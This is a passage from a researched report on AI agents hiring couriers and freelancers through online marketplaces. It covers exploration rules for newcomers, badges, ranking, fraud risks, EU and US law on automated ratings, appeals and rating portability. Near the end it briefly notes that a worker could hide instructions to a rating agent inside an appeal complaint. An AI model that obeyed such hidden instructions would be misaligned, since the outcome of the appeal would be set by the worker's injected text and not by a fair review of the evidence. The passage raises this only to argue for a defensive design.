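The third method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. The applicants that strict recruiters chose did no better in interviews, which suggests that recruiters had no hidden insight. The researchers looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Those who scored high on either algorithm were more likely to be hired. Those who scored high on the exploring algorithm were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

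The bonus produced a far more varied group of interviewees with little or no loss in hires. The 5-point gap between the two algorithms is within the noise when the researchers follow it over time. But "quality" here means that the company's own managers said yes, and only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. The study is also a reconstruction in which neither algorithm chose a real interviewee. Over 16 months the researchers saw no clear sign of either one learning, so they had to test learning in simulations. The exploring algorithm detected the change sooner when they made Black applicants' prospects improve steadily in the data, and it sharply cut a minority group's interviews when they made that group's prospects worsen.

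A quota did much worse. When Li and colleagues made the ordinary algorithm match the racial mix of the applicants in every batch of 100, its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. Strong candidates arrive unevenly, so the quota forced poor choices in some weeks and blocked good ones in others. A marketplace that reserves a share of jobs for newcomers would do better to set that share over months than over each day's listings.

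### Agencies, tests and badges

Someone who knows a newcomer can vouch for them. In *Landing The First Job*, Stanton and Thomas (2014) studied more than 1,100 small agencies on oDesk, typically founded by a successful worker who recruited people from the same city or university. Each member's profile shows the agency's average rating, and the founder takes a share of the member's pay. Agency members were at least 75% more likely to find any work than similar independent newcomers, and their first hourly wage was 20% higher.

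The advantage of agency membership faded as workers earned their own ratings. Good feedback raised independent workers' wages by 10% and agency members' by 3%, as one would expect if the agency's name had mainly made up for missing information.

Agencies could profit from vouching because they kept their members. oDesk let an agency delete the feedback a member had earned there, so leaving could mean starting again without a record, and over 97% of memberships lasted for the worker's whole career on the site. Bad members' ratings also stayed in the agency's average permanently, which gave founders a reason to be selective. Agencies help people who know a founder, and membership was much less common in simple work. In technical fields, 49% of new workers belonged to an agency, compared with 18% elsewhere, and couriers are probably closer to the second group.

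Workers don't need connections to take skill tests, but oDesk's tests did little for newcomers. Those in Pallais's comparison group had passed 2.7 tests on average, and only 12% found work. Stanton and Thomas point out that nobody checked who sat a test or how often, and that workers could hide their scores. A worker with a one-in-five chance of passing by luck has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and can then show only the pass. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a worker will turn up. Pallais suggests simulated jobs that measure diligence as well as skill. For example, a marketplace could pay each new courier to carry an identical dummy parcel across town to a recipient who records when it arrives.

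Making a badge harder to earn may attract more newcomers at first, even though they lack the record to earn it. In 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with one that required, among other things, 100 sales and $3,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months and very few complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared 400 product categories, some of which lost many more badges than others. In the first three months, a 10% larger loss of badges went with 1.2% more new sellers. This effect had disappeared by the second half of the year, but the average quality of new sellers remained higher.

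When most decent sellers have a badge, lacking one looks bad. Once the badge is harder to earn, more decent sellers lack it, so not having one hurts newcomers less. Very good sellers also had more to gain from a rarer badge. Entry therefore rose among the best and worst sellers and fell among those in the middle. Most of these "new" sellers (86.7%) already sold something else on eBay, so the study is less informative about complete beginners. In the American Economic Association article *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Xiang Hui, one of the researchers, suggests that a site may want a lower standard for taxi rides, and likewise for parcels, because passengers just need a competent driver.

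An additional, easier badge looks more promising for newcomers. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* reports a field experiment on a large shopping site that added a badge which was less demanding than the top one and depended less on past sales. Demand for good new sellers rose, their service improved, and more of them later reached the top badge, but some established sellers eased off and settled for the easier one. Badge design can also favour large sellers. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) found in *Designing Quality Certificates* that sales became more concentrated among large sellers after eBay changed its criteria again. These effects matter more with AI buyers because shopping models respond strongly to badges.

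### Reserved places in search results

Shopping and travel sites often rank new listings higher than they otherwise would. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes a method that reserves the first few places for proven items, then gives each later place to a new item with a fixed probability, favoring the more relevant new items. *Solving Marketplace Cold Start at Scale with Ranking* describes how GetYourGuide, a site for tours, guarantees new listings exposure at set positions. An app store in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) assumes that new advertisers are of high quality and corrects that estimate as results come in. Of the advertisers who joined in the first week of the data, 80% had their ads shown at least 100 times in six months.

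Giving newcomers more exposure can do little harm to a platform's overall results. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports that a boost that gave new listings 8.5% more first-page views left total bookings unchanged. Airbnb's engineers could measure the short-term harm to search results accurately but found the long-term benefit hard to quantify. *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) reports that sales of new products rose 5.39% in a large online experiment when Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, gave them their own channel in its search results.

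Listing newcomers doesn't ensure that they get hired, though. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026) shows in theory that placing a new product beside strong rivals protects revenue, but customers then buy the rivals and the site learns nothing about the new product. AI buyers would make this worse. If agents weighed ratings as Allouah and colleagues' shopping models did, a newcomer shown at the site's average rating of 4.5 beside nine couriers rated 4.8 would get between 1% and 2.5% of the jobs, compared with 10% under an even split. A reserved place in the list would do little to make agents choose newcomers, so a site that wants them to work has to reserve jobs for them.

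### Putting exploration into an agent's instructions

The most direct method is to instruct the agent to give one in ten low-stakes jobs to workers with fewer than three ratings. The instructions have to define "low-stakes" in terms the agent can check, such as a replaceable item worth under $20 with no fixed deadline. Suppose an agent runs 200 such errands a year, and newcomers succeed 70% of the time against 80% for established couriers. The 20 trial jobs would lead to two extra failures on average. If a failed errand costs $15 to repeat, the rule costs the owner $30 a year.

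The number of trial jobs each person gets matters as much as the share of jobs used for trials. With Li and colleagues' bonus of 1.96, the established courier with 80 successes in 100 jobs scores 0.87 and a newcomer with no record scores 1.07, so the newcomer gets the next job. One failure lowers the newcomer's score to 0.80, and the work goes back to the established courier. A newcomer who would succeed nine times in ten therefore has a 10% chance of losing the work after one job. With three guaranteed jobs, that newcomer would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least twice, compared with 50% for someone who succeeds half the time.

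A site can also display how uncertain each score is. Ten successes in ten jobs suggest a true success rate between about 72% and 100%, and 80 in 100 suggest one between 71% and 87%. The effect on newcomers depends on which end of the range the agent uses. A cautious agent that ranks by the lower end would place couriers with these two records almost level, even though the newer one has never failed, and would place complete beginners last. An exploring agent ranks by the upper end, which favors newcomers. The site therefore has to tell agents how to use the range.

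Letting ratings fade with age reduces the head start of people who joined early. Suppose a rating loses half its weight every six months, and couriers collect ten ratings a month. A courier with five years of work has 600 ratings, but they count as about 90. After six months, a newcomer would have half the veteran's weighted total, compared with one-eleventh without fading.

Giving older ratings less weight does nothing by itself for a worker who has stopped getting jobs, because all of that person's ratings lose weight together and the average stays the same. The average moves only if the site also mixes in imaginary ratings at the site's average, which gain influence as the real ones fade. With 20 imaginary ratings at 4.5, a courier with 100 ratings averaging 4.2 would rise from 4.25 to 4.33 after an idle year. A courier averaging 4.9 who took that year off to care for a child would drop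 from 4.83 to 4.72. The easier badge in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* is the nearest thing to a test of giving history less weight, but it changed the entry requirement, not how much older ratings count.

None of these rules creates work. If RentAHuman had reserved a tenth of the places it listed in February 2026 for workers without a record, and given each worker three jobs, it would have given a start to about 400 of the more than half a million workers it claimed to have.

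### Who pays, and who could cheat

In most marketplaces, buyers unknowingly bear the risk of trying new sellers. *The importance of exploration in online marketplaces* observes that sites learn about new sellers by matching them with existing buyers, who are their most valuable users and may have a bad experience. The platform is better placed to bear this risk, since it earns a commission on every later job and so recovers part of the loss. But Airbnb's engineers note that exploration has little appeal when plenty of good listings are empty, and an errand site with far more applicants than jobs is in the same position.

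A subsidy for newcomers also invites fraud. If a site pays buyers $5 to try a new courier on a $20 job and charges a 10% commission, one person can act as both buyer and courier, pay the $2 commission and collect $5. Fake jobs are profitable whenever the subsidy is larger than the commission. Waiving the commission instead of paying a subsidy removes the profit, but it lets newcomers fake their first ratings for free. A site could instead refund the commission once several unconnected buyers have hired the same person.

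Sybil accounts could take the reserved jobs. An operator with 50 new accounts and three guaranteed jobs on each would get 150 jobs, worth $3,000 at $20 apiece. This is a little harder with errands, because somebody has to carry each parcel, but one person with a language model could do translation or data entry for all 50 accounts. An identity check would help, and the site could require it only when a worker claims a reserved job, so that people who can't pass it could still use the rest of the site.

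### Experimenting on people

A trial job gives a worker a chance, but it is also an experiment that can harm them. MIT's ethics committee allowed Pallais to give low ratings, but not detailed comments on workers rated below 4, for fear of harming them. A newcomer to a marketplace who fails one delivery faces a similar risk, because the one-star rating stays public. The marketplace could wait and publish the first three ratings together, so that newcomers aren't judged on a single bad day but a poor record is still visible.

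An agent that hires a less proven courier for the benefit of future buyers is spending the parcel owner's money to help strangers, so the owner should decide whether to allow it.

Exploration bonuses raise a harder problem when they depend on race or gender, because treating applicants differently on those grounds can expose an employer to legal challenge in the United States. The algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* used both. When Li and colleagues removed them, the Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%, and estimated quality fell slightly. A marketplace can avoid most of the legal risk by basing the bonus on the number of ratings instead. Every newcomer would then get the bonus, but it would not help people like Dev, who has a long record of unfairly low ratings.

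Reserving jobs for newcomers takes work from established workers, and losing a tenth of their income may matter more to couriers than two failed errands matter to a buyer. A site could take the reserved jobs first from its busiest couriers, who might otherwise turn down some of the work.

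## Explanation, appeal and the right to carry ratings elsewhere

Reserved jobs help couriers who have no ratings, but not those who have been rated unfairly. For example, if an AI buyer supplies the wrong address, then leaves one star and disputes the fee, a courier with ten earlier five-star ratings drops to an average of 4.64.

The courier may want the reasons, the fee, a corrected record, or a way to take the ten good ratings to another site. The law treats these as separate requests. The courier can make them only to the marketplace or to the person or firm behind the agent, and may never learn who that person or firm is.

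### What a platform in the EU must provide

The broadest rights come from the EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which requires member states to pass national laws that achieve set results. It covers work that people do in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. Most of its rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees.

| What a worker can demand from the platform | When |
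|---|---|
| Which data its systems use, including customers' ratings, and how much each main factor counts | By the first working day, and on request |
| An explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and a contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for restricting an account or refusing payment | By the day the decision takes effect |
| A review of the decision, with a written answer | Within two weeks of the request |
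| Correction of a decision that broke the worker's rights, or compensation | Within two weeks of the decision |
| Ratings and reviews in a form that another platform can read | Free of charge |

The deadlines for answers and corrections are poorly coordinated. A courier who complains on the tenth day could get an answer on the 24th, ten days after the correction was due.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Restriction includes limiting someone's access to jobs, so courts may have to decide whether ranking a courier at the bottom of search results counts.

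These rights cover the platform's decisions, not a customer's rating. The courier can challenge what the marketplace does because of the one-star rating, such as withholding the fee, and might win the money back even if the rating stays. If the marketplace's own AI had rated the delivery, the courier would have a better case against the rating itself. The platform is also responsible for outside firms that process data on its behalf, but a buyer's agent works for the buyer.

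The directive does not cover sites that only display workers or advertise requests. RentAHuman also matches workers with requests, holds the money and settles disputes, so it seems to organise work rather than just advertise it. A site that only lets agents search profiles might fall outside the directive.

Platforms must also check at least every two years how their automated decisions affect people, including whether they treat workers equally. But the systems that manage workers are not allowed to infer anyone's race. Platforms therefore probably couldn't use a program to guess ethnicity from real couriers' names, as the restaurant researchers did. Rating the same delivery under different invented names would avoid the problem.

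### Four countries met the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in Hungarian by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The original article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear other governments will weaken existing labour laws.

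*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) notes that even Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, had called on the government to produce one.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A courier in Milan can now rely on a national law against a marketplace, but a courier in Berlin can't yet. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers, but the money doesn't go to workers. The International Labour Organization has adopted a treaty on platform work, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

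### When a score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies in every member state and generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and those the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

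In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, in the largest case so far on automated decisions about platform workers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, which dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human review.

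The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The fine came six years later and doesn't repay the drivers' lost income, so they would have to claim compensation separately.

Uber removed the drivers itself, but an AI marketplace may only calculate an average rating, after which hundreds of buyers' agents each reject the courier. The Court of Justice considered a similar split in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated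 it.

If agents reject everyone rated below 4.8, a courier can argue that the marketplace's calculation of the average decides who gets work. The marketplace could answer that a simple average of past ratings isn't a prediction like a credit score, that people supplied the ratings, and that losing one errand is not a serious effect. The point about people fails if agents supplied the ratings, and the point about seriousness is weaker if the courier loses most of their work because of the same average. A hidden "trust score" that combines ratings with other data would be closer to SCHUFA's product than a visible average is.

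In a later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court specified what the explanation must contain. An automated credit check had prevented a woman from getting a phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she could ask for an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A courier could use that ruling to ask how an average rating of 4.64 affected the search ranking, but a copy of the formula would not be enough if the courier couldn't follow it.

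The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the court treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data. The candidate could correct a record that misstated the examiner's assessment, but could not use the right to change wrong answers. By the same reasoning, a courier could challenge the comment "delivered to the wrong address" if the agent's message gave that address. The star rating is harder to correct because it is an opinion, even when it rests on a factual error.

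Ratings that ignore the reasons for a failure can be unlawful on other grounds. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The court found this discriminatory.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban on automated decisions. An early draft from the Council, which represents member governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council settled its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing ban remains in force.

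### The client nobody can name

JURIST's commentary lists an agent's developer, the company that owns the account, and the platform as possible parties to a contract with the agent. A courier who can't tell which one hired them won't know where to send a complaint. The client's identity also matters in several other ways under European law.

The GDPR doesn't cover what private people do for purely personal or household reasons. Someone whose assistant rejects a courier for a family errand may therefore owe the courier nothing under it, while a firm using the same assistant would have duties. The exemption doesn't cover publishing a rating on an open website, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003) that posting personal data for anyone to read isn't a household activity.

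The type of client an AI agent hires for can affect which rights a courier has against the marketplace. The platform directive's right to explanation and review excludes "business users", which a 2019 regulation defines as people and firms that sell to consumers through an online platform. A self-employed courier may therefore be excluded if they deliver for private customers but covered if they deliver only for firms. If the agent doesn't disclose its client, neither the courier nor the marketplace can be sure whether the right applies.

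Business users have separate rights to receive reasons and to complain under the 2019 regulation. But a negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026) lists that regulation among the laws the GDPR reform would repeal. Unless the final text preserves those rights, some freelancers could lose them without gaining the directive's protections.

The EU's AI Act could fill part of the gap. It classes software for recruiting, evaluating or assigning work to people as high-risk, and the category explicitly includes access to self-employment. Firms using such systems will have to arrange human oversight and tell workers that the systems are in use, but the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties may not cover a general-purpose assistant whose maker never intended it for hiring, and they don't apply to individuals using AI for personal errands.

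### American law

No general federal law in the United States gives workers the right to contest their ratings. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a locksmith's claim that Yelp was responsible for his low star rating, because Yelp had only averaged its users' scores. A marketplace would have a weaker defence if its own AI wrote the review.

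Three other bodies of law might help in some cases:

| Law | How it could help the courier | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews | Penalises people who buy, sell or invent reviews, including with AI | The agent really hired the courier, and an agent acting for a firm may not be a "consumer" |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lets people see and dispute reports that agencies compile for employers, usually with an answer in 30 days | It exempts a buyer's account of its own dealings, and courts may not treat a single errand as employment |
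| Employment discrimination laws | Can make a company that screens applicants for others liable | They mostly protect employees and job applicants, not the self-employed |

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software, arguing that its scores are reports that applicants should be able to see and dispute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company whose software screens applicants could be liable as the employers' agent. The next year she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue age discrimination claims together. If courts applied similar reasoning to marketplaces, a site that ranks workers for buyers could be liable for its ranking, even though each buyer makes the final choice.

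The Civil Rights Act of 1866 covers race discrimination in contracts with freelancers, but the worker has to prove intent. An agent that hires by average rating may pass on customers' prejudice without any intent to discriminate.

Seattle comes closest to the European approach. Since January 2025, large app companies there have had to give reasons for removing workers and let them challenge the decision, and they can't remove someone solely for a low average rating. The rule doesn't cover how workers rank in buyers' search results.

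### Do appeals work?

The best reason to expect appeals to help is that platforms make many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The survey counts reversals, so it doesn't show the effect of a legal right to appeal. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the half who were not reinstated may include workers whom the platform wrongly turned down. The survey also covers closed accounts, not ratings. A person can check whether a driver committed fraud, but may find it harder to decide whether a delivery deserved three stars or four.

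Human review can also be a formality. Uber said staff had reviewed its removal of several drivers for suspected fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their role was little more than symbolic. Wilson, Sim and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily reviewers defer to software. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, some with advice from a simulated AI. Without this advice, people chose applicants of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases.

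A right to information may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Wright and colleagues looked for them at 391 employers and found 18. Some of the others may not use such software, but outsiders can't tell which ones do.

Someone reviewing the rating of the courier who was given the wrong address would need to see the agent's messages as well as the courier's photographs. A reviewer who sees only the photographs will probably agree with the agent. The same is true of a second language model, which is also likely to share some of the first one's errors. The reviewer should decide before seeing the original rating, because both people and models tend to move towards an earlier judgement.

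Reviewing an appeal can cost a marketplace more than it earns on the job. Suppose it earns $2 on each $20 job and pays a reviewer $24 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $4. If workers appeal three jobs in every hundred, reviews cost $12, out of the $200 the site earns on those hundred jobs. The site can afford that, but charging workers for appeals to save the money would deter those who earn least from appealing.

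### Whether appeals inflate ratings

An open appeal gives a worker another way to put pressure on a rater, so it could make ratings even more generous. The closest experimental evidence comes from Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who followed their eBay study with laboratory markets in which both sides could agree to withdraw their ratings after a dispute. Traders started giving bad ratings regardless of how the other side had behaved, so that they could bargain over withdrawing them. Ratings became less accurate, and traders trusted one another less. The damage was smaller when only one side could cheat and only the rater could withdraw a rating.

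That evidence counts against letting the two sides negotiate, but it is less relevant to appeals to an independent reviewer. Ratings can also inflate without any appeals, as they did on the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied.

Appeals raise the average rating even when every removal is correct, because workers appeal only low ratings. Suppose a site has 900 five-star ratings and 100 one-star ratings, 40 of them unjust. The average is 4.60. If reviewers remove only the unjust ratings, it rises to 4.75. If they also remove 15 deserved one-star ratings, it rises only to 4.81, but a quarter of the bad jobs disappear from the record. A marketplace should therefore have a second reviewer check a sample of removed ratings, and track the share that were deserved instead of the average.

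An owner who has to answer ten appeals a week could tell the agent to give everybody five stars. The marketplace can reduce that temptation by taking evidence from its own records and contacting the owner only when something is missing. It could also check a random sample of five-star ratings, so that it examines careless praise as closely as careless criticism.

The agent that gave the rating shouldn't decide the appeal, because a worker could hide instructions to it in the complaint. An appeal form with fixed fields for the address, time and photographs would make this harder than an open conversation would.

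### Taking ratings to another site

If the appeal fails, the courier can try to move to another platform. The GDPR's right to move data covers only data that people have provided themselves, so it excludes what customers wrote about them. The platform directive's right also covers ratings and reviews, and a worker can have them sent directly to another platform. Unlike the right to have a decision reviewed, this right also covers business users.

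The new site doesn't have to display or count the ratings a worker brings. The old site must respect customers' privacy, so it may need to remove a name or home address from a comment. This is less of a problem when the buyer is a firm's agent, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

Imported ratings can help a worker who is new to a site. Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek (2020) found in an online survey experiment that a good reputation on one sharing platform increased trust on another. The effect depended on how well the platforms matched, and even an excellent record could do harm when they matched poorly. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis studied moves between kinds of work, using more than a million jobs on oDesk. Models that accounted for the category in which a worker had earned each rating predicted later feedback up to 25% more accurately than simple averages.

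The survey measured people's trust, and the oDesk study measured prediction within one site. Neither shows that a legal right to move ratings gets anyone more work. An AI buyer might miss the mismatch between types of work that made people wary, and treat 4.9 stars for dog walking as evidence of translation skill.

A site that accepts ratings from elsewhere can count them for less than its own. Suppose it starts everyone with 20 imaginary ratings at its average of 4.5, and a courier brings 200 ratings averaging 4.9 from another site. If each imported rating counts as a quarter of a rating, the courier starts at 4.79 instead of 4.5. The site should also ask for the old site's average, because 4.7 is a poor score where most workers have 4.85 but a good one where most have 4.5.

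Direct transfer between sites prevents a worker from editing the file, but someone could still set up a small marketplace, stage 200 jobs on it and export the results, so the receiving site needs to know which sites check payments. Workers will also choose what to import. The courier with the wrong address might move ten five-star ratings and one bad one, while somebody with an average of 3.9 would leave the record behind and start as a newcomer. As more good workers import their ratings, buyers may come to see an empty profile as a bad sign, which would make it harder for people who have never worked on any platform to get their first jobs.
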